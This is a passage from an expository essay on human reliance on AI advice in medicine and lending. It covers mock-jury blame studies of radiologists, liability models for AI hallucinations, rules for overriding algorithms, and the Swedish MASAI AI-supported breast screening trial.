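Tacconelli and colleagues conclude that both influences were still present in 2023 in all three of their groups, though their sizes differed a good deal. Among Americans, the penalty for going against the AI fell to 0.42 points, about a third of what it had been, and the penalty for the unusual dose fell to 0.29. The question's wording had also changed, which may account for some of the drop. German adults cared slightly more about usual practice than about the AI. German physicians took off about 0.5 points for going against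 the AI, while their smaller penalty for the unusual dose could be due to chance.

Tobia and colleagues treat the AI's advice as wrong in the versions where the doctor accepted it and right in those where the doctor overrode it. All four doctors therefore relied on the AI inappropriately by the per-decision standard. But participants generally put less blame on the doctors who over-relied than on those who under-relied.

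### Radiologists who miss a finding

Michael Bernstein and colleagues studied cases in which a patient sues a radiologist for missing something on a scan. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes the experiment, in which more than 1,300 members of the public acted as jurors. One case involved bleeding in the brain, and the other a chest abnormality in a patient who later died. In the brain case, the share who sided with the patient depended on what the participants learned about the AI:

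| What participants learned | Sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| Nothing about an AI | 56% |
| The AI missed the bleed too | 50% |
| The AI missed the bleed too, and a stated share of its all-clear results are wrong | about 33% |
| The AI found the bleed | nearly 75% |

The radiologist made the same mistake with the same result each time, so the outcome can't explain the differences in blame. Participants blamed the radiologist more when the radiologist disagreed with an AI that was right. Agreeing with an AI that was wrong did little to reduce blame unless participants also learned the AI's error rate. The gap between 56% and 50% could be due to chance. Bernstein thinks many people assume AI "gets everything perfect" and feel more sympathy for radiologists once they learn that it doesn't.

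The same group then tested whether how the radiologist works affects blame. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 282 people read about a radiologist who overrode an AI that had correctly flagged a problem. Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports that nearly 75% found the radiologist at fault when the radiologist had read the scan once, compared with 53% when the radiologist had read it twice. The final answer, the AI's advice and the harm were the same in both cases, so the extra care made the difference. AJMC (2026), a medical journal's news service, notes that nobody yet knows whether a second reading would help a radiologist when the AI also misses the problem.

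### Limits of the experiments

In all these experiments with AI, the patient came to harm, so they can't show how much of the blame came from the outcome itself. *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution in a human–AI legal decision*, which uses a fictional legal case, has the same limitation. To measure the effect of the outcome, researchers would have to tell some participants that the patient recovered, as Baron and Hershey did. The dose experiments also lack a version without an AI, so they don't show whether a hospital would face more lawsuits if it bought one.

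Reading a short story is also very different from sitting through a trial, where jurors hear experts from both sides. Most malpractice cases settle before reaching a jury, although lawyers negotiate with a likely verdict in mind. Nobody knows how low a rating has to be before a juror would hold a doctor liable, so a rating of 3.87 out of 7 can't be read as a verdict.

The samples have limits too. Tacconelli and colleagues analyzed answers from only 1,202 of the 2,291 American adults who took part, because the others didn't finish or failed attention checks. The physicians in the study came from academic hospitals and may have had less experience with malpractice cases than court-appointed experts. The study also used a single cancer case, which is a narrow basis for conclusions about medicine in general.

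### Blame for both kinds of mistake

In a 2025 article in *JAMA Health Forum*, Patil, Myers and Lu-Myers argue that people expect doctors to know when to trust an AI, and blame them for accepting its mistakes as well as for overriding its good advice. In Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Rx* (2025), Christopher Myers, a professor at the university's business school, warns of "an immense, almost superhuman, burden on physicians".

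In the running example, even a doctor who picked the right side of every disagreement would make 30 mistakes in 1,000 cases, which is why the burden is superhuman. If people judge each case by its result, the doctor can't avoid blame, however they use the advice.

The law may add to the problem. According to *Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare*, doctors who negligently follow a flawed recommendation can face a malpractice claim. If AI tools become part of standard care, doctors who ignore them may face one as well. Psychiatrists interviewed for *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence* worried about their legal position when their assessment of a patient differs from the AI's.

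The experiments partly support this argument. Half of Bernstein's participants sided with the patient when the radiologist had agreed with the AI's wrong advice, so following the AI doesn't reliably protect a radiologist from blame. But participants were much harsher on a radiologist who had overridden correct advice.

### What a self-protective doctor would do

Judging by outcomes does not automatically lead doctors away from the rule that is best for patients. By the same reasoning as the cost threshold for treating a disease, accepting the AI's answer is better for patients when

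chance the AI is right > harm of accepting wrong advice ÷ (harm of accepting wrong advice + harm of overriding right advice)

A doctor who cares only about avoiding blame uses the same formula with blame in place of harm, and if blame is proportional to harm, the threshold is the same. When every error is equally harmful and attracts equal blame, a doctor who can't tell which advice is wrong minimizes both blame and harm to patients by accepting all of it. The doctor is still blamed unfairly 100 times, but has no reason to change the rule.

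When blame is out of proportion to harm, it distorts how self-protective doctors use AI advice. They accept too much of it if people are too hard on doctors who override correct advice, and override too much of it if people are too hard on doctors who accept wrong advice.

The dose experiment suggests that the first distortion is more likely. As a rough illustration, a doctor's blame can be measured as 7, the top score, minus their rating. In 2020, the doctor's blame was 1.23 for accepting wrong advice to give the standard dose and 3.13 for overriding right advice. Suppose that one of the two doses will harm the patient and that the harm is the same either way. The patient does best if the doctor gives the dose more likely to be safe, so the threshold for accepting the AI's dose is 50%. The self-protective doctor's threshold is 1.23 ÷ (1.23 + 3.13), or 28%. If the AI's dose has a 35% chance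 of being the safe one, this doctor still gives it, although the other dose is almost twice as likely to be safe.

When the AI recommends the unusual dose, the same calculation gives a threshold of 44%. With the American ratings from 2023, the thresholds are 41% for standard advice and 48% for unusual advice. All four thresholds are below 50%, so they lead to over-reliance by the policy standard, but those from the 2023 ratings imply only a mild distortion. Tobia and colleagues add that a doctor who is confident enough that the advice will cause harm should override it despite the legal incentive.

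With scans, the direction depends on the AI's answer. Suppose again that a missed disease costs the patient 9 and a false alarm costs 1, so that it is best to act as if the disease is present when its chance is above 10%. A radiologist who weighs the patient's costs but also counts losing a lawsuit as a cost of 20 has a lower threshold. If every miss led to a lawsuit and juries decided as Bernstein's participants did, the thresholds would be:

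| AI's result | Radiologist's cost of a miss | Radiologist's threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Disease | 9 + 0.75 × 20 = 24 | 4% |
| No disease | 9 + 0.50 × 20 = 19 | 5% |
| No disease, and the jury learns the AI's error rate | 9 + 0.33 × 20 = 15.6 | 6% |

Like the doctor who fears a lawsuit in the earlier example, this radiologist orders some follow-up tests that do patients more harm than good on average. By the policy standard, the radiologist over-relies on the AI when it reports disease and under-relies on it when it reports none. Most missed findings never lead to a lawsuit, so the effect would be smaller in practice.

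The same thing can happen in any job where only one kind of mistake is discovered. A bank clerk whose manager counts defaults has a reason to accept every forecast of default and override some forecasts of repayment, because nobody can count the refused applicants who would have repaid.

Blame can also change how doctors work. If a second reading lowers the risk of losing a lawsuit, radiologists who want to protect themselves will read scans twice, even when the second reading is very unlikely to change the answer. This helps patients if it finds more disease, but otherwise it delays other patients' results.

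### Whether the user or the developer pays

The law could instead hold the company that built the AI responsible. *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2025) compares the two arrangements in an economic model. A user chooses between a safe activity, which earns nothing, and a risky one, which is profitable but may harm other people. An AI recommends one of them, but it sometimes hallucinates, which makes its recommendation no better than a coin toss. The user can pay for a check that may reveal a hallucination. If harm occurs, the user loses reputation, regardless of who pays the compensation.

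Suppose an architect earns 10 by going ahead with a design. If the design is unsafe, it causes 40 in harm to others and the architect loses 5 in reputation. Of 1,000 designs, 300 are unsafe. The AI is reliable for 800 and hallucinates on the other 200. It approves 660 designs, including 100 on which it hallucinated, and 30 of those 100 are unsafe.

If a check reveals a hallucination, the architect is back to a 30% chance that the design is unsafe. What happens next depends on who is liable:

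- If the architect pays for the harm, going ahead is worth 10 − 0.3 × 45 = −3.5, so the architect stops.
- If the developer pays, going ahead is worth 10 − 0.3 × 5 = 8.5, so the architect continues.

When the developer pays, the check can't change the architect's decision, so it isn't worth making. When the architect pays, a check that detects 80% of hallucinations would stop 80 of the 660 approved designs and save 3.5 on each one stopped. The check is then worth making if it costs less than about 0.42 per approved design.

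De Chiara and colleagues show that when an AI's accuracy is fixed, holding the user liable leads to the best choices about both the activity and the checking. But customers can't observe how much a developer spends on accuracy, so only the threat of liability gives the developer a reason to spend more. The researchers conclude that users should be liable only when checking the AI's output is essential, and that it is better to hold the developer liable once the AI is accurate enough to use without checks.

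Developer liability can also reduce the use of AI, even though it protects users from compensation claims. Users know that with that protection they will have little reason to check the AI's output, so they may avoid using it rather than risk their reputation on unchecked answers.

Improvements can also backfire. Better underlying technology may lead people to stop checking while checks are still worthwhile, and if people become better at checking, the developer may supply a less accurate AI. De Chiara and colleagues also consider a rule under which the developer pays only if the user has checked the output. This would leave fewer situations in which the user should be liable, but a court would need proof of the check. These results are purely theoretical, and the model leaves out the jurors' habits of blame described above.

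### When a bad outcome is evidence of carelessness

Fok and Weld object to judging reliance by its outcome because nobody knows the outcome when they decide, but the person who judges the decision later may know little besides the outcome. Baron and Hershey accept that, without other information, it is reasonable to infer from a bad outcome that the decision was bad. They point out that governments hold inquiries into space shuttle accidents but not into policies that turn out well. Outcomes are particularly useful when decision-makers have a motive to mislead people about what they knew. Baron and Hershey's experiments are evidence of bias only because participants had all the information the decision-maker had.

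Suppose one radiologist in ten is careless and misses 30% of bleeds, while the others miss 5%. If each reads an equal share of 1,000 scans with bleeds, the careless radiologists miss 30 and the careful ones miss 45. The careless radiologists read 10% of the scans but account for 40% of the misses. A miss is a good reason to investigate, but the radiologist who made it is still more likely to be careful than careless.

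The AI's answer can also be evidence of whether the radiologist was careless. Careless radiologists probably miss many bleeds that are easy to see, while careful ones mostly miss faint ones. Suppose the AI finds 27 of the 30 bleeds that careless radiologists missed but only 15 of the 45 that careful ones missed. A radiologist who missed a bleed then has a 64% chance (27 of 42) of being careless if the AI found it, but only a 9% chance (3 of 33) if the AI missed it too. Bernstein's participants may therefore have had a sound reason to blame a radiologist more when the AI had found the bleed, and not just an exaggerated faith in AI. The argument fails if the AI detects things that even a careful person can't see, or if it flags so many healthy patients that a careful radiologist would often override it.

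People have less need to make these inferences when they have direct evidence of how the radiologist worked. Participants who knew that the radiologist had read the scan twice were less likely to find fault, even though the outcome was just as bad. Software can record the radiologist's first answer, the AI's answer, and the time spent on the scan before the final report. When a decision turns out badly, Baron and Hershey suggest reconsidering it from the decision maker's point of view, and this record would make that much easier.

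## Setting a general rule and allowing exceptions

It is easier to judge how a radiologist used an AI if the hospital said beforehand how radiologists should use it. A hospital or bank can choose a general rule, such as "accept the AI's answer when its confidence is above 95%", based on the overall results the rule produces, and still let staff depart from it when a particular case calls for it. The policy standard then applies to the rule, and something closer to the per-decision standard applies to the departures.

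### The broken leg

The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the classic example of a justified exception in *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). Suppose a formula that uses a professor's age, subject and personality gives a 90% chance that he will go to the movies tonight. His doctor then reports that he has just broken his leg. Anyone sensible would disregard the formula, because a broken leg outweighs all the factors it includes but is too rare to be one of them.

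Meehl did not think every unusual feature of a case works like a broken leg. He quoted the psychologist Gordon Allport, who had objected to saying that a delinquent from a broken home has an 80% chance of reoffending because 80% of such delinquents do. Allport argued that this delinquent is certain either to reoffend or to go straight, and that someone who knew all the causes could predict which. Meehl agreed that each case is unique. But someone deciding today doesn't know all the causes, and the 80% may be the best information they have.

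*Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989), by Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl, reviews studies of clinicians who saw a formula's answer and could overrule it. There were few such studies, but in all of them the clinicians would have been more accurate if they had always accepted the formula's answer. They made too many exceptions, and more of their changes were wrong than right. In one study, a formula for detecting progressive brain dysfunction from intelligence tests was right in 83% of new cases. Experienced clinicians were right in 58% of cases on their own and in 75% when they also saw the formula's result.

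Suppose that, in the running example, 20 of the 1,000 files contain a decisive fact that the AI lacks, and that the AI is wrong on all 20. A clerk who overrides the AI only in those cases gets 920 right instead of 900. Now suppose the clerk also overrides it in 60 files that contain something striking but unimportant, and that the AI is right in 55 of them. The clerk gains five right answers, loses 55 and ends up with 870. At that rate, about 24 overrides of the second kind are enough to cancel the benefit of the 20 justified ones.

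Dawes and colleagues thought that clinicians might beat the formula if they overrode it less often, but nobody had tested this properly. One way to encourage restraint is to allow exceptions only for facts that the AI did not have. A clerk who overrides a forecast because of a missed payment is probably counting it twice, since the AI has seen the payment record. If the clerk phones the applicant and learns that she starts a new job on Monday, the clerk probably has a fact that the AI lacked, as in the broken-leg example.

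### Dividing the cases in advance

An organization can also decide in advance which cases a person needs to see. It starts with past cases that have known answers and were not in the AI's training data. It sorts them by something known before the decision, such as the AI's confidence or whether its answer is yes or no. For each group, it measures how often the final answer is right when the AI decides alone, when a person checks the AI's answer, and when a person decides without seeing it. It then chooses the method for each group that best balances expected errors against people's time. Finally, it tests the resulting rule on new cases, because the grouping may have worked on the old ones partly by chance.

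Suppose that this procedure gives the following numbers of right answers in the 1,000 cases:

| AI's confidence | Cases | AI alone | Person checks the AI's answer | Person without the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 600 | 594 | 590 | 430 |
| Medium | 250 | 220 | 235 | 165 |
| Low | 150 | 86 | 95 | 105 |

If a person checks every answer, 920 are right, compared with 934 if the organization uses the best method for each group, which also leaves people only 400 cases to handle. In the high-confidence group, people who check the AI's answers introduce more errors than they correct. In the low-confidence group, people do better without the AI because its wrong answers mislead them.

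When some errors are worse than others, the organization compares expected harm instead of the number of right answers. For example, if missing a disease is worse than treating a healthy patient, a clinic might need to check an answer of "no disease" even when it would accept "disease" at the same level of confidence without a check.

The AI can also pick out cases that people did not. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes a study, ScreenTrustCAD, in which two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. Any case with an AI score above a set level went to a discussion meeting, even if neither radiologist had flagged it.

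### Giving each X-ray to the AI or the doctor

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, measured all three methods with 227 radiologists. The radiologists read chest X-rays from a set of 324 past patients at Stanford. For each possible abnormality, they estimated the probability that it was present and said whether the patient needed treatment or follow-up. Sometimes they saw only the X-ray, and sometimes they also saw the AI's probabilities, the patient's clinical history, or both. The AI used only the X-ray. Most of these conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers treated the average opinion of five experienced chest specialists as the right answer.

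The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Radiologists who saw its probabilities moved their own estimates 18% closer to them but did not become more accurate on average. The clinical history, however, reduced their average error by 4%. Like the news of the professor's leg, it was information the AI lacked.

Seeing the AI's probability for a condition improved the radiologists' assessments when that probability was near zero and made them worse when it was intermediate. More information can't harm someone who uses it rationally, so the radiologists must have combined it badly with what they already knew. In the statistical model that fits their answers best, they gave the AI's prediction only about a quarter of the weight appropriate for independent evidence. They also treated it as independent, although it was based on the same X-ray they were reading.

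From these results, Agarwal and colleagues calculated the best method for each probability the AI might give. They counted a radiologist's time as $10 per patient and the AI's as free. Based on the radiologists' own choices, they treated a false alarm as half as bad as a miss. For airspace opacity, a cloudy area in the lungs, the AI should decide almost every case alone if a miss costs less than $100. If a miss is costly enough, radiologists should handle 51% of cases, most of them without seeing the AI's prediction. Compared with a radiologist who reads every X-ray alone, the most accurate division of cases would make fewer costly errors and save $4.90 per patient.

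This division of cases between radiologists and the AI depends on radiologists combining the evidence badly. A radiologist who combined it perfectly would work with the AI in most cases, and the AI would decide only 21% of cases alone even when a miss costs $10,000. Training radiologists to combine the evidence better could therefore change which rule is best.

The researchers calculated this rule but did not try it on patients. They point out that radiologists may read X-rays differently if they know which cases they are being given. The calculation also deals with one condition at a time, but a radiologist who must check an X-ray for one condition may as well check it for others, so the real savings would probably be smaller.

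### The Swedish breast screening trial

Researchers in southwest Sweden have tested a divided procedure on real patients, in a randomized trial known as MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence). Two radiologists normally read every screening mammogram in the Swedish program. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women either to this standard procedure or to one in which an AI first gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. The AI-supported procedure had these rules:

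- One radiologist reads mammograms with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10.
- For scores of 8 to 10, the AI marks suspicious areas. Radiologists turn the marks on only after reading the images without them.
- Radiologists recall women in the top 1% of risk for further tests, except for obvious false alarms.

The table combines results from Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, with the final results from 2026.

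| | AI-supported | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled for tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share of these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

The AI-supported procedure found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings. It led to 772 false alarms, against 765 with the standard procedure.

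The trial's main measure was interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening and before the next one. The researchers had set out to show that the new procedure would not increase interval cancers by more than 20%. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report 1.55 per 1,000 women with the AI and 1.76 without it. Allowing for chance, the true difference could be anything from 35% fewer to 18% more, so the procedure met its target. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* announces the 12% drop that the researchers counted, but it could easily be due to chance.

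The AI-supported procedure found 76 more cancers at screening, but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers. Most of the extra cancers would therefore probably not have been found before the next screening. Finding them early helps women whose cancers would have become dangerous, but others may have been treated unnecessarily. Hernström and colleagues argue that most of the extra cancers mattered, because they were mainly small invasive cancers and there was no increase in the least aggressive type of early growth. The trial did not measure deaths.

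### What the trial can say about a single reading

A randomized trial tests a procedure much as the policy standard tests a rule. Women were assigned to a procedure at random, so luck is an unlikely explanation for the 76 extra cancers. The results also include any mistakes the radiologists made in using the AI. A hospital can therefore adopt the whole procedure without knowing which individual readings were right.

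The totals can't show whether a radiologist was right to dismiss the AI's mark on a particular mammogram. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier studies that found highly suspicious signs on the previous mammogram in 20 to 30% of interval cancers. At that rate, radiologists could have caught about 16 to 25 of the 82. To judge those readings, a researcher would have to check each mammogram to see whether the AI had marked the tumor and whether a radiologist had dismissed the mark.

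The trial doesn't show which part of the procedure led radiologists to find more cancers, either. It could have been the risk scores, the marks, the instruction about the top 1%, or the second readings concentrated on the riskiest women. The radiologists also knew which women were in the AI-supported group and may have read their images more attentively. Researchers could learn more by running the AI on the standard group's images and comparing how radiologists with and without its help handled cases with the same score.

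No group of women had their mammograms read by the AI alone, so the trial can't show how much the radiologists added. Its success is therefore compatible with Agarwal and colleagues' finding that the AI alone often did better than a radiologist who used it.

### Assessing the people who apply the rule

A manager who blames a radiologist for every missed cancer also blames them for misses that the rule allows. A fairer assessment would consider how well the radiologist applied the rule and chose when to depart from it.

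Adherence is the share of cases that a person handles as the rule requires. Springer Medicine reports that among the first 80,000 women in the Swedish trial, the AI put 490 in the top 1% of risk. Radiologists recalled 189 of them, or 38.6%, though the rule allowed them to dismiss only obvious false alarms. They seem to have made many more exceptions than the rule was meant to allow, as the clinicians did with their formulas.

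But their choices may have been good. Of the 189 women they recalled, 136 had cancer (72%), compared with 16% of the other women they recalled in the AI-supported group. For the remaining 301 to match that 16%, about 48 would need to have had cancer. That seems unlikely, since the whole AI-supported group had only 82 interval cancers by the end of the trial, although some tumors could have come to light later. Low adherence is a reason to investigate, and the rule may need changing.

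The reviewer's reasons are the best evidence of whether a single departure from the AI's advice was justified, provided the reviewer writes them down before anyone knows the outcome. A good reason is a fact that the AI lacked, that someone else can verify, and that is strong enough to outweigh the AI's record. For example, "new employment contract, start date confirmed by phone" meets these conditions, but "something felt off" does not. A colleague can grade the reasons without knowing how the case ended, which avoids outcome bias. An accountable decision-maker can also meet the duty to explain by giving these reasons to the person affected.

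The success rate of overrides is the share that turn out to be right. By the break-even rule, overrides improve results on yes/no questions only if this rate is above 50% when all errors are equally bad. The rate can be lower when the override guards against the worse error. One person's rate is often too uncertain to use. Someone who overrides the AI 20 times in a year and is right 12 times could have been guessing, since guesses would be right at least that often about a quarter of the time.

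Managers can get more reliable figures by grouping overrides by reason across the whole staff. If clerks overrode 200 forecasts because the applicant had a confirmed new job, and were right in 140 cases, the bank should add a question about confirmed new jobs to its application form, so that the exception becomes part of the rule. If they were right in only 60, the bank should stop accepting a new job as a reason to override.

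The success rate of a reviewer's overrides leaves out the exceptions they should have made and didn't, and someone who never overrides the AI has no success rate. The organization can look for missed exceptions by having a second person examine a random sample of the cases where the reviewer accepted the AI's advice.

### When the software, the cases or the staff change

A rule fits the AI and the cases it was tested on. The Swedish trial used version 1.7 of its AI software. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* finds that version 2.1 gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, up from 87.1% with version 1.7. For interval cancers, the share stayed at about 45%. A hospital that updates the software but keeps the rule therefore changes which women get a second reading. This update looks like an improvement, but another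 might not be, and the trial's results strictly apply only to version 1.7.

The danger is greatest where nobody checks the AI's answers. In the example with three levels of confidence, the AI decides 600 cases alone and is right in 99% of them. If its accuracy there fell to 95%, it would make 30 errors instead of six, and the organization might not notice. To check, the organization could have a person decide a random 60 of those cases without seeing the AI's answers. The person would often disagree with the AI, so the organization would need the true answers, or a careful expert review, to tell who was wrong. It would then expect to find three AI errors in the sample at 95% accuracy, compared with fewer than one at 99%, which would be enough warning to justify a larger check.

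People can also lose the skill that exceptions depend on. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, finds the strongest evidence of benefit in breast screening and colonoscopy. But *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues, reports that after four Polish centers began using AI, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 22.4% of the colonoscopies they did without it, down from 28.4% before. Patients may have differed between the two periods, so the study can't prove that using AI caused the drop.

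The Swedish trial was better protected against this problem than ordinary practice would be. Radiologists rolled a die before each session to decide which group of women's images they would read, so they did about half their sessions without the AI. They also read each image before turning on the AI's marks. A hospital that adopts the procedure can still have its radiologists read each image first, but they will no longer get regular sessions without the AI unless the hospital schedules them. Lund University reports that many Swedish regions have begun to introduce AI-supported screening.

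If the AI takes all the easy cases, the people who remain see only difficult ones. They may forget what an ordinary case looks like and therefore how to recognize an unusual one. An organization can prevent this by giving them some easy cases, though this takes some of the time it hoped to save.

### Harm to small groups

A rule can improve results overall and still make them worse for some people. The Swedish researchers checked for this by age and breast density. Dense tissue makes tumors harder to see, but Diagnostic Imaging (2026) reports that among women with extremely dense breasts, AI-supported screening found 71.1% of cancers, compared with 60% for standard screening. The researchers could not check ethnic groups because they did not collect data on ethnicity.

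Even a very large trial provides little evidence about a small group. Suppose that 2% of women have a condition that makes the AI score their tumors too low. The trial would have included about 1,060 such women under each procedure, and standard screening would have found about five cancers among them. If AI-supported screening found only three, it would have missed two cancers that standard screening would have caught. Nobody could tell this difference from chance, and the 76 additional cancers found overall would hide it.

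Hospitals can pool records over several years to get enough cases, if they record who belongs to the group. They can also ask the group's members and their doctors which cases seem to go wrong, since someone who treats these women every week may notice a pattern that doesn't show in the totals. Until the figures exist, a hospital could count belonging to a group the AI was barely tested on as a valid reason for a second reading.
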